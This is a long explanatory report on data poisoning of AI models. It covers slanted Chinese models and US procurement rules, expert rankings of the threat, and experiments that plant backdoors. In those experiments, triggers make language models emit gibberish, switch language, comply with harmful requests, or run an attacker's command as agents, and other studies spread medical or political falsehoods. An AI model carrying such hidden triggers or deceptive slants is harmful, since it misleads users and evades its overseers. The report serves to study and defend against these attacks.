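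A buyer cannot work out from the ratio alone how often a user would get such an answer, because 4% against 1% and 40% against 10% both give a factor of four. The ratio also does not show the cause. DeepSeek may have trained the models to comply with Chinese censorship, or the models may have learned the narratives from web text that includes state propaganda. Even deliberate censorship for the Chinese market need not be an attack on foreign governments, although a foreign ministry that used the models would get the same slanted answers.

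Later US evaluations vary in what they report. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, includes a "CCP alignment score". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST listed nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model could do well on all nine and still give slanted answers about Taiwan.

Experiments support that concern. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, treated the model's builder as the attacker. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run its trained parameters), on slanted answers about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. In some versions, asking about the subject was enough to trigger the slant. Another model rated how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The most effective method raised the average rating from the original model's 0.13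 to 0.48, while the score on a broad multiple-choice exam stayed about the same. With that method, a poison rate of 5% worked as well as 100%.

Adding a favourable slant was much harder. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, barely below that of the original model, partly because the original was already positive about these subjects. Two defences reduced the planted slant, but they either made the model noticeably less capable or needed a lot of computation. The exact figures may not carry over to current models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the main tests used a small version of it.

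In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees called for restrictions on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that companies that adopt a model also adopt its developers' priorities and assumptions. It warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in behaviour. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists recommendations, including barring China-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

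If a buyer cannot inspect the training data and tests may miss the problem, excluding suppliers who answer to a rival government is a defensible precaution, even without proof that anyone planted a slant. But the committees' investigation centred on three companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and the foreword to their report covers commercial dependence and hacking at least as much as slanted answers. A ban would also be hard to enforce because, according to the report, people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Another of the report's recommendations, an AI bill of materials listing what a product contains, would help if suppliers filled it in honestly.

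### Federal rules on bias, and the buyer's own slant

US rules on bias in purchased language models apply to American suppliers too. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

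The order allows suppliers to show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results. The instructions could reveal a slant that the supplier wrote into them, but not one that the model learned from poisoned training data. Test results would reveal a learned slant only if the tests covered the subjects it affected.

Critics object that the rules let the government impose its own slant. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, so the government has taken a side on a contested question while demanding neutrality. A supplier that wants to keep its contracts has a reason to train its model to favour the administration's views, and other customers may then use the same model. Supporters can reply that every buyer sets specifications and that the order also forbids slant in the other direction. That reply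 would be stronger if someone independent of the administration decided what counted as neutral.

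## Why do some experts rate data poisoning below other threats?

An attack that works on a public dataset may still take more effort than it is worth to a criminal. In February 2019, 31 people met in London for two days to judge which crimes involving AI deserved the most concern over the next 15 years. They placed data poisoning in the middle of the list, below faked video calls and driverless cars used as weapons. They thought it could be harmful and profitable, but hard to carry out.

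### The London workshop

The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London organised the workshop with a team of researchers, who published the results in 2020. Fourteen delegates came from universities, seven from companies and ten from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction, and the delegates could add their own.

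Six groups, each with a mix of backgrounds, rated the crimes on four scales. Harm covered damage to victims or society. Profit measured how far the crime would achieve its purpose, which could be money, terror or a ruined reputation. Achievability measured how feasible the crime was, given the technology, data and engineering it needed. Defeatability, despite its name, was scored higher for crimes that were harder to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. The groups had to judge each scale separately, so when they rated harm, for instance, they assumed that the crime had succeeded.

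For each scale, a group placed sticky notes on a grid of 16 spaces, arranged in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. This method, a simple form of Q-sorting, forces the ratings into a bell shape. The top and bottom spaces hold only one crime each, so the groups could concentrate on the extremes instead of arguing over small differences in the middle. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same and averaged the groups' scores. They then rescaled the averages to give each scale a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

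The organisers counted 18 crimes in the final ranking but described 20. Six ranked high, with fake audio and video used to impersonate people at the top. The other five were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Data poisoning ranked medium, along with military robots and the sale of fraudulent AI services. Exploiting existing bias ranked low, along with burglar robots and art forgery.

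The low rating for bias is of little use to a benefits office, because the organisers had in mind tricks such as gaming YouTube's recommendations or Google's search rankings, which are already common and often legal. By contrast, a gang commits fraud if it files false claims from a district where a model seldom flags anyone.

### The scoring rule

The organisers combined the four scores into one:

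$$\text{threat} = \min(A + D,\; H + P)$$

Achievability (A) and defeatability (D) together represent how likely a crime is to succeed, and harm (H) and profit (P) represent its impact. The rule takes the lower of the two sums, A + D and H + P, so a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging.

As an invented example, suppose that poisoning scored −1.2 for achievability and 0.2 for defeatability, a total of −1.0, and 0.6 for harm and 0.5 for profit, a total of 1.1. The threat score is the lower total, −1.0. Even a harm score of 3 would not change it. But if the delegates had put achievability at 0.5, the threat score would rise to 0.7. Harm and profit would limit the threat score only if achievability were above 0.9.

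A crime with low achievability can still rank high if it is hard enough to stop. The delegates also gave attacks on AI-controlled systems lower scores for achievability, since an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. Those attacks still ranked high, partly because complex systems are difficult to defend. The organisers were unsure how much weight each scale deserved and described their approach as only broadly indicative.

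The delegates considered poisoning harmful and profitable, so its place in the ranking depends on how feasible it is. If they underestimated its feasibility in 2019, or if it has become more feasible since, that is a reason to rank it higher, even if all their other judgments were right.

### The two reasons for low achievability

The organisers gave data poisoning a low achievability score because trusted data sources tend to be hard to change and, since many people use them, are frequently scrutinised. They also note that corrupting a source would do more damage the more widely people used and trusted it, which would make the sources most worth poisoning also the best protected.

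The account of the workshop relies on its writers' impressions of the delegates' views, as they kept no systematic record of the discussions. The two reasons therefore summarise what delegates seemed to think, and nobody at the workshop tested them.

They also fit some sources much better than others. A benefits office's case files are hard for a stranger to change, but hardly anyone outside the office sees them, and a corrupt caseworker already has access. Web text is heavily used for pretraining, but anyone can publish it, and no developer could read more than a tiny fraction of what it collects. An official statistical series is closer to what the delegates seem to have had in mind, because few people can edit it and thousands of analysts would notice a strange figure.

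Even frequent scrutiny of a dataset helps only if people look for the right thing. An analyst could study total spending in a benefits dataset for years without noticing that someone had changed 11 labels in 100,000.

### Weaknesses of the ranking

A forced ranking shows how a crime compares with the others on the list, not how often it happens or will happen. If every crime became twice as easy to commit, the order and the scores would stay the same. Faking a voice or a face has become much easier since 2019, which alone could push poisoning down the achievability scale, even if poisoning had become easier too.

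The panel was small and mostly British, with three company delegates from Poland. Data from six groups were not enough for the organisers to analyse in detail how far the groups disagreed. The organisers also acknowledged that current events, including worries about election interference and disinformation, had influenced the ratings. During the workshop, news broke that the creators of a text generator thought it might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers cite this story to support the high achievability score for AI-written fake news.

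The workshop took place almost four years before ChatGPT was released. The organisers' examples of poisoning were an airport X-ray scanner that learns to miss certain weapons and an investment adviser that learns to make recommendations an attacker can profit from. Such systems would probably learn from specialised data that outsiders rarely have access to. Neither example involves a model that learns from text anyone can publish, and researchers have since planted backdoors in such models with as few as 250 documents.

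The categories also overlap. A smuggler who poisoned the airport scanner would be disrupting an AI-controlled system, which the workshop ranked high, and arguably also evading AI detection, which it ranked low. The same act could therefore appear at three levels of the ranking, depending on which category a group was rating.

### What other assessments asked

A year after the workshop, poisoning ranked first in a set of industry interviews. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, four of them in government. Each organisation chose the one attack that would affect it most. Poisoning received 10 votes and model theft 6. Backdoors, which were listed separately from poisoning, received 4. The published votes total 29, one more than the number of organisations.

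The result conflicts less with the London ranking than it seems to. In their interviews, Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would do the most damage, but not how likely poisoning was. The London delegates also thought poisoning could be very harmful. One security analyst said that attacks on AI models looked "futuristic" next to targeted phishing and malware, and only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

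The voters also had little experience of such attacks. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the field. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016 after users taught it to produce offensive messages. Three of the four government organisations gave no satisfactory answer when the interviewers asked whether they had the tools to secure their AI systems.

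A later survey of 139 people who worked with AI, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked for reasons. Before describing any attack, the questionnaire asked about their most pressing security problem. Poisoning came up in seven answers, more than any other attack on a model, but 35 answers concerned ordinary security problems such as access control.

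The questionnaire then described poisoning without naming it and asked how relevant it was. Respondents who thought it irrelevant most often said that outsiders had no access to the training data, a reason given in 14 answers. In eight answers, respondents doubted that any attacker would be motivated or able to do it, and in only three did they describe the attack as hard to carry out. The access argument is essentially the same as the first London reason, and in this survey it came from people describing their own systems.

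The argument that attackers lack access to training data also overlooks insiders. One respondent reported that a partner company's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This was one of only two poisoning cases that respondents described, which supports the view that poisoning is rare, but it also supports the view that outsiders' lack of access is the wrong way to judge the risk.

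Such surveys measure impressions as well as knowledge. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. Respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it.

### Who can reach the training data?

A second, larger survey by mostly the same team checked the claim about access more directly. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, questioned 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public.

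A dataset that outsiders cannot access can still contain public data. Among respondents who said that outsiders had no access, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took some of their training data from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from there. An attacker who cannot open a company's files could still corrupt a public source before the company copies it. Of all respondents, 48.1% also fine-tuned models from other suppliers, so they depended on training data they had never held.

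These figures do not show how much data an attacker could change. Even if a company takes 80% of its data from the web, an attacker may be able to alter only a few pages. Grosse and colleagues found that academic research often assumes attackers can alter far more. They cite a review of 16 poisoning studies, of which 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered even more. Few of their own respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, since most used either a lot of public data or none.

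The survey weakens the claim that attackers cannot reach training data, but it also weakens the evidence from many of the experiments that made poisoning look alarming. Attacks that need to poison only a tiny share of the data matter most in practice. The respondents came mostly from industry, and many built models for a living. A council that buys a finished product may know even less about where the product's training data came from.

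### Two recent assessments

In April 2026, Hershkovitz called poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability". He argues that it is often easier to attempt than a conventional cyber operation, because an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it, without breaking into anything. His view is nearly the opposite of the London delegates', but he is thinking mainly of open sources such as Wikipedia and public model libraries, while they considered it hard to change a trusted source.

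His wider definition also makes the threat look more feasible, since tampering with the pages a system retrieves can be much easier than altering what a model learned. He does not rank poisoning against other crimes on a common scale. One of his four example cases is the warfarin study, in which researchers attacked their own models and no patient received a wrong dose. Israel's cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research arm supported the project, which may help explain its focus on national security.

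The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, groups risks by the harm they cause. Its risk chapters cover crime, influence, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The lack of a chapter on poisoning is not evidence of a low rating, because poisoning is a technique that could contribute to several of these harms, including cyberattacks and influence.

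### Attacks that worked only in their designers' settings

Technical research also gives reasons to rate poisoning low. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested four well-known attacks on image classifiers under the conditions the attacks' designers had originally used. The attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

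Small changes to the training process or the target picture made the attacks much less successful. Many developers randomly flip and crop their training pictures to help a model generalise. The two attacks aimed at a single picture had not been tested against this, and it cut their success rates to 51% and 19%. One of the two worked only 7% of the time if the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for. A smuggler who poisoned a scanner's training data to make it miss one particular bag would have a similar problem, because the bag would seldom lie on the belt at the expected angle.

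The researchers also built a common test for these attacks and two newer ones, using small photographs in ten classes. The attacker controlled 1% of the training pictures and could change each only slightly. The table gives the success rates in per cent. "Known" and "unknown" refer to whether the attacker had the network the victim then fine-tuned, and the last column is for networks the victim trained from scratch.

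| Attack | Designers' setting | Known network | Unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26 |

The four older attacks almost always fail when the victim trains a network from scratch. Bullseye Polytope, a newer attack, succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the network, which is realistic if a public body fine-tunes a model that anyone can download. On a second, more varied set of pictures, it also succeeded in 44% of trials when the victim trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many methods pose no practical threat but that some recent ones are a cause for concern.

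The study also undermines the usual measure of an attacker's budget, the poison rate. When the researchers kept the rate at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, the attacks' success rates varied with no consistent pattern. A poison rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would need against a larger or smaller dataset.

All these attacks use slightly altered pictures with correct labels, which is one of the most difficult ways to poison a model. The benchmark therefore gives little reassurance about a benefits caseworker who can enter false labels and has no need to hide changes in pixels. It is more reassuring about an outsider trying to slip a few altered photographs into a police force's training set.

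### Why attackers may prefer simpler means

Even when data poisoning would work, an attacker may have easier ways to get the same result. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that security depends on costs, with attackers choosing the cheapest method that works and defenders giving priority to the most likely attacks. Many academic attacks rely on the "gradients" of the title, which are calculations that show how to change an input, step by step, to push a model towards a wrong answer.

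To find out what real attackers do, the researchers examined a security company's detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were simple, such as blurring or cropping a logo or leaving out the company's name, and nothing suggested that anyone had calculated a gradient.

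They also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or specially crafted inputs. The database covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, but so few results suggest that the forecast was far too high.

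A model is usually only one of several obstacles an attacker faces. A spammer on Facebook has to get past separate checks for automation, fake accounts, suspicious activity and forbidden content, and often cannot tell which one blocked a post. Similarly, corrupting the model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances would not guarantee a payment, because the department also sends a random group of requests to staff.

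The evidence has two important limits. First, an investigator who finds a crafted page usually cannot tell whether its maker used mathematics or guesswork. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the paper's lead author, Giovanni Apruzzese, said in a 2023 talk, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Second, the main case studies all concern evasion, so they provide no direct evidence of how often people corrupt training data.

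*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), another study of evasion, applies the same argument to software that detects intruders on computer networks, where a real attacker normally cannot inspect the model or query it freely.

The argument for rating poisoning below other threats is strong when an attacker wants a single favourable decision. A claimant can forge a payslip today, or a caseworker who takes bribes could approve the claim, but poisoned labels have no effect until the office retrains its model.

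Poisoning can become more attractive than forgery when the attacker wants to influence many decisions. Suppose that forged papers good enough to pass a check cost £100 per claim, while bribing a caseworker to change some training labels costs £10,000 and lets later claims through without a check. At these invented prices, poisoning is cheaper for more than 100 claims. The bribe also brings a delay and a risk of exposure, which would raise the break-even point.

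Poisoning can itself be simple. Changing a label takes no mathematics, and an insider might do it in an ordinary case-management system. An influence campaign already publishes large amounts of text for people to read, and if a developer collects that text for pretraining, the campaign may reach the model at no extra cost.

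## How much false data does a large language model need?

A campaign that publishes a few hundred false articles adds almost nothing to the text a large language model learns from. Developers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and even a mid-sized model may train on hundreds of billions of them. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker control of 0.1% of the pretraining data.

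If that assumption were right, large models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters would get 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters would get 260 billion. If 0.1% of those tokens had to be poisoned and each false document contained 1,680 tokens, an attacker would need about 7,000 false documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger.

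### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the clean data grew. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, following the 20-token rule. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each version with three random seeds, for 72 runs in total.

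The poison planted a backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used before. The model should write normally until it meets the trigger and then produce gibberish. To measure this, the researchers compared the model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, using a quantity called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

T is the number of tokens in the text, and p_t is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones, so gibberish scores very high. The researchers judged that an increase in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged.

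The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was more than 200 by the end of training at every model size. The number needed for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250, and it did not rise noticeably with the size of the model or the dataset.

The 250 documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest training set was tiny:

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

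The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual 12 billion training tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents, and still learned the backdoor.

The researchers then tried a different behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

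Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the training data, though they found no clear rule. When they also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of answering German questions in English, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. That test favoured the defender, because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot write such examples.

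Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. Gibberish is also simple to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. A benefits office would also notice gibberish from its chatbot much sooner than plausible but wrong advice.

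### Fine-tuning on a few thousand records

The size of the dataset also made little difference when Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

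They repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers. For the German backdoor, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

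Here n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For any chosen success rate, β grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For a success rate of 80%, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about a sixth. The formula is a rough guide, because the published 0.9 is rounded and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

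Suppose the benefits office fine-tunes a model on 3,000 of its own letters, 75 from each of 40 caseworkers. Seventy-five is within the range of 50 to 90, so a single dishonest caseworker might be able to plant a backdoor of this kind. Someone could later activate it by putting the trigger in a letter to the office. Collecting ten times as many letters from other staff would give little protection. Limiting how many examples one person can contribute would help more.

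The office's risk would depend on its training settings. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed varied from 20 to 90 with the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed could remove the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the attack's success rate was close to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests, perhaps because of its size, its learning rate or the tuning method that OpenAI's service uses.

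### Models that act on a computer

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, so a backdoor in one could affect its actions as well as its text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command, even if all the later training was clean. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. At the main poison rate of 0.1%, the attacker controlled about 100 million of those tokens.

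The researchers then turned each model into an agent in three stages. They fine-tuned it on examples of good answers, trained it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and had it practise on command-line tasks that a program could check. None of this data contained poison. The attacker in this scenario knows nothing about the later stages and can only add documents to the pretraining text.

The study compared two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. An ordinary trigger is text that the target's staff might include in a request without the attacker's help. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent after all three clean stages, averaged over three training runs.

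| Trigger | Parameters | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Rare | 4 billion | 1.8 | 10.5 |

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different commands each time. For the last column, the researchers gave the agent about 1,000 requests, 32 times each, and counted a request as a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once. This happened for 92.7% of the requests. On a single attempt, the agent produced the command about half the time.

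If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

With the rare trigger, p is 1.8% for the largest model, and the formula gives a 44% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a small group of requests. On those requests the agent gave the attacker's command about 17% of the time, and on the rest it never did in 32 attempts.

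Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt figure by arguing that a working agent encounters the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker trying to break into a ministry with thousands of staff. But those staff would make many different requests rather than repeat the same one 32 times, so the danger from the rare trigger depends on whether anyone makes one of the vulnerable requests. For the ordinary trigger, the one-attempt figure is already alarming.

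The backdoor was well hidden. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on tests of general ability, and they produced the attacker's command in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts when the request didn't contain the trigger. But the backdoor's strength varied a lot between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs that differed only in their random seed.

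The form of the poison also made a large difference. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, produced the results in the table. Sample conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger in the largest model, even with 32 attempts. The researchers suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. If this hypothesis is correct, developers who look for poison by searching for suspicious transcripts could miss the more effective kind.

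The attack became much weaker at lower poison rates. This was tested on the largest model with the rare trigger, using one training run for each rate. With 32 attempts, the success rate was 20% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents or about 500,000 tokens. The slight rise at the lowest rate is probably chance, since a twentyfold cut in poison should not make the attack stronger. At that rate, about seven in 10,000 single attempts succeeded.

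The 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' study were not enough for this attack. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five further runs, covering all three model sizes, and never saw the attacker's command after the later training. The comparison is not exact, because Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens long, so their 250 contained about an eighth as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250. The behaviour was also harder to learn and had to survive later training. Still, the figure of 250 comes from one simple backdoor, and a public body should not treat it as a general threshold.

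### Medical misinformation

Backdoors need a trigger, but people running an influence campaign would often prefer a falsehood that appears whenever someone asks about the subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack with medical misinformation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They substituted false articles for some of the text in The Pile, a public collection that many developers have used for pretraining.

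The researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics, and the researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write the false articles. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material. The resulting models made more harmful statements about the targeted topics and also about medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

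The researchers then reduced the amount of poison to see how little would still do harm. According to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines raised harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that poison rate, but the figure means little without the error rate of a clean model.

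An increase of 4.8%, though small next to a backdoor that works half the time, could matter in a public health service, where a model may answer the same question for thousands of patients and a wrong answer can injure someone. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Instruction tuning did not repair the poisoned models, but a filter that checked answers against a database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

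The researchers also estimated that attacking Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Llama 2 had 20 times as much training data as the models in the vaccine test, so they multiplied the number of articles by 20. This assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data. If a fixed number of articles were enough, 2,000 would do. Cost is no obstacle in either case, and the harder part for an outsider may be getting the articles through a developer's collection and filtering.

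### Preferences and false stories

Two studies from 2026 planted opinions or beliefs without a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

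A poison rate of 0.001% raised the largest model's preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 63.7%, and a rate of 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of this shift. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept about 14%.

Larger models therefore lost more of the planted preference, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments larger agents were more likely to carry out the planted command. The studies differ in what they planted, how they trained the models afterwards and how they measured success. Both used small models, so neither gives a firm basis for predicting what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

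Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight already pretrained models on false statements. The largest has 48 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. After training on 1,000 statements that named the wrong capital for a country, the models preferred the false answer in at least 95.8% of direct tests. They used the false fact less consistently in a guessing game, where a fixed rule picked one of eight cities based on their yes-or-no answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

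Their other experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 short passages from the posts, mixed into other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

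The model repeated the story of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. It did so in three after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in one after training on neutral text. The false story appeared most often in public briefings, in seven of nine. The number often changed, and only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure of 183, so someone searching the output for that number would have missed the other eight.

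A press office that asks a model to draft a briefing could run into this problem, but the false passages made up 1.76% of the additional training text, a far larger share than the 0.00016% that 250 documents made up in Souly and colleagues' largest training set. The result applies best to an agency that continues training a model on a modest collection of documents, and much less to a few false posts among the billions of pages in a pretraining set.

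### Why a count may matter more than a share

Training minimises the average error over all the data, and the poison's contribution to that average depends on its share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write this as:

$$L_{\varepsilon}(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{P}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{Q}(\theta)$$

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters, L_P for the error on clean data, L_Q for the error on poisoned data, and ε for the poison rate. The formula seems to support the old assumption, since a smaller ε gives the poisoned data less weight.

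The weight of the poisoned data, ε, matters only if learning the backdoor makes the model fit the clean data worse, and clean text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger. In the ideal case, learning the backdoor does not change the loss on clean data, L_P, so the parameters that minimise the total loss produce the backdoor however small ε is.

Ordinary mislabelling, by contrast, takes more false records as the honest data grows, because every honest record of that type counts against the false ones. In the earlier benefits example, a caseworker had to relabel 11 of 30 frauds among 200 similar claims to bring the fraud rate below 10%. With 300 frauds among 2,000 similar claims, the caseworker would have to relabel 101.

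The formula describes a model that has finished learning, but real training stops earlier. A model may therefore need to be trained on poisoned documents a certain number of times before it learns the pattern, which would explain why 100 documents failed and 250 worked. Souly and colleagues hypothesize more specifically that the attack's success depends on how many training steps include poison. In each step, the model's parameters are adjusted once, using one batch of data. When the researchers put many poisoned examples in each batch, the attack required more of them in total, which fits the hypothesis but does not prove it.

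Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset any dilution by the extra clean data that larger models receive. Their main comparison cannot separate the two effects, because model and dataset grew together. The fine-tuning experiments are more informative because they kept the model the same, and increasing the data a hundredfold had little effect. Clean data still has some effect, however, since long clean training weakened the German backdoor. In a dataset of 2 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about 8 billion tokens apart. That is eight times the longest average gap at which the gibberish backdoor worked, and a model might forget more between them.

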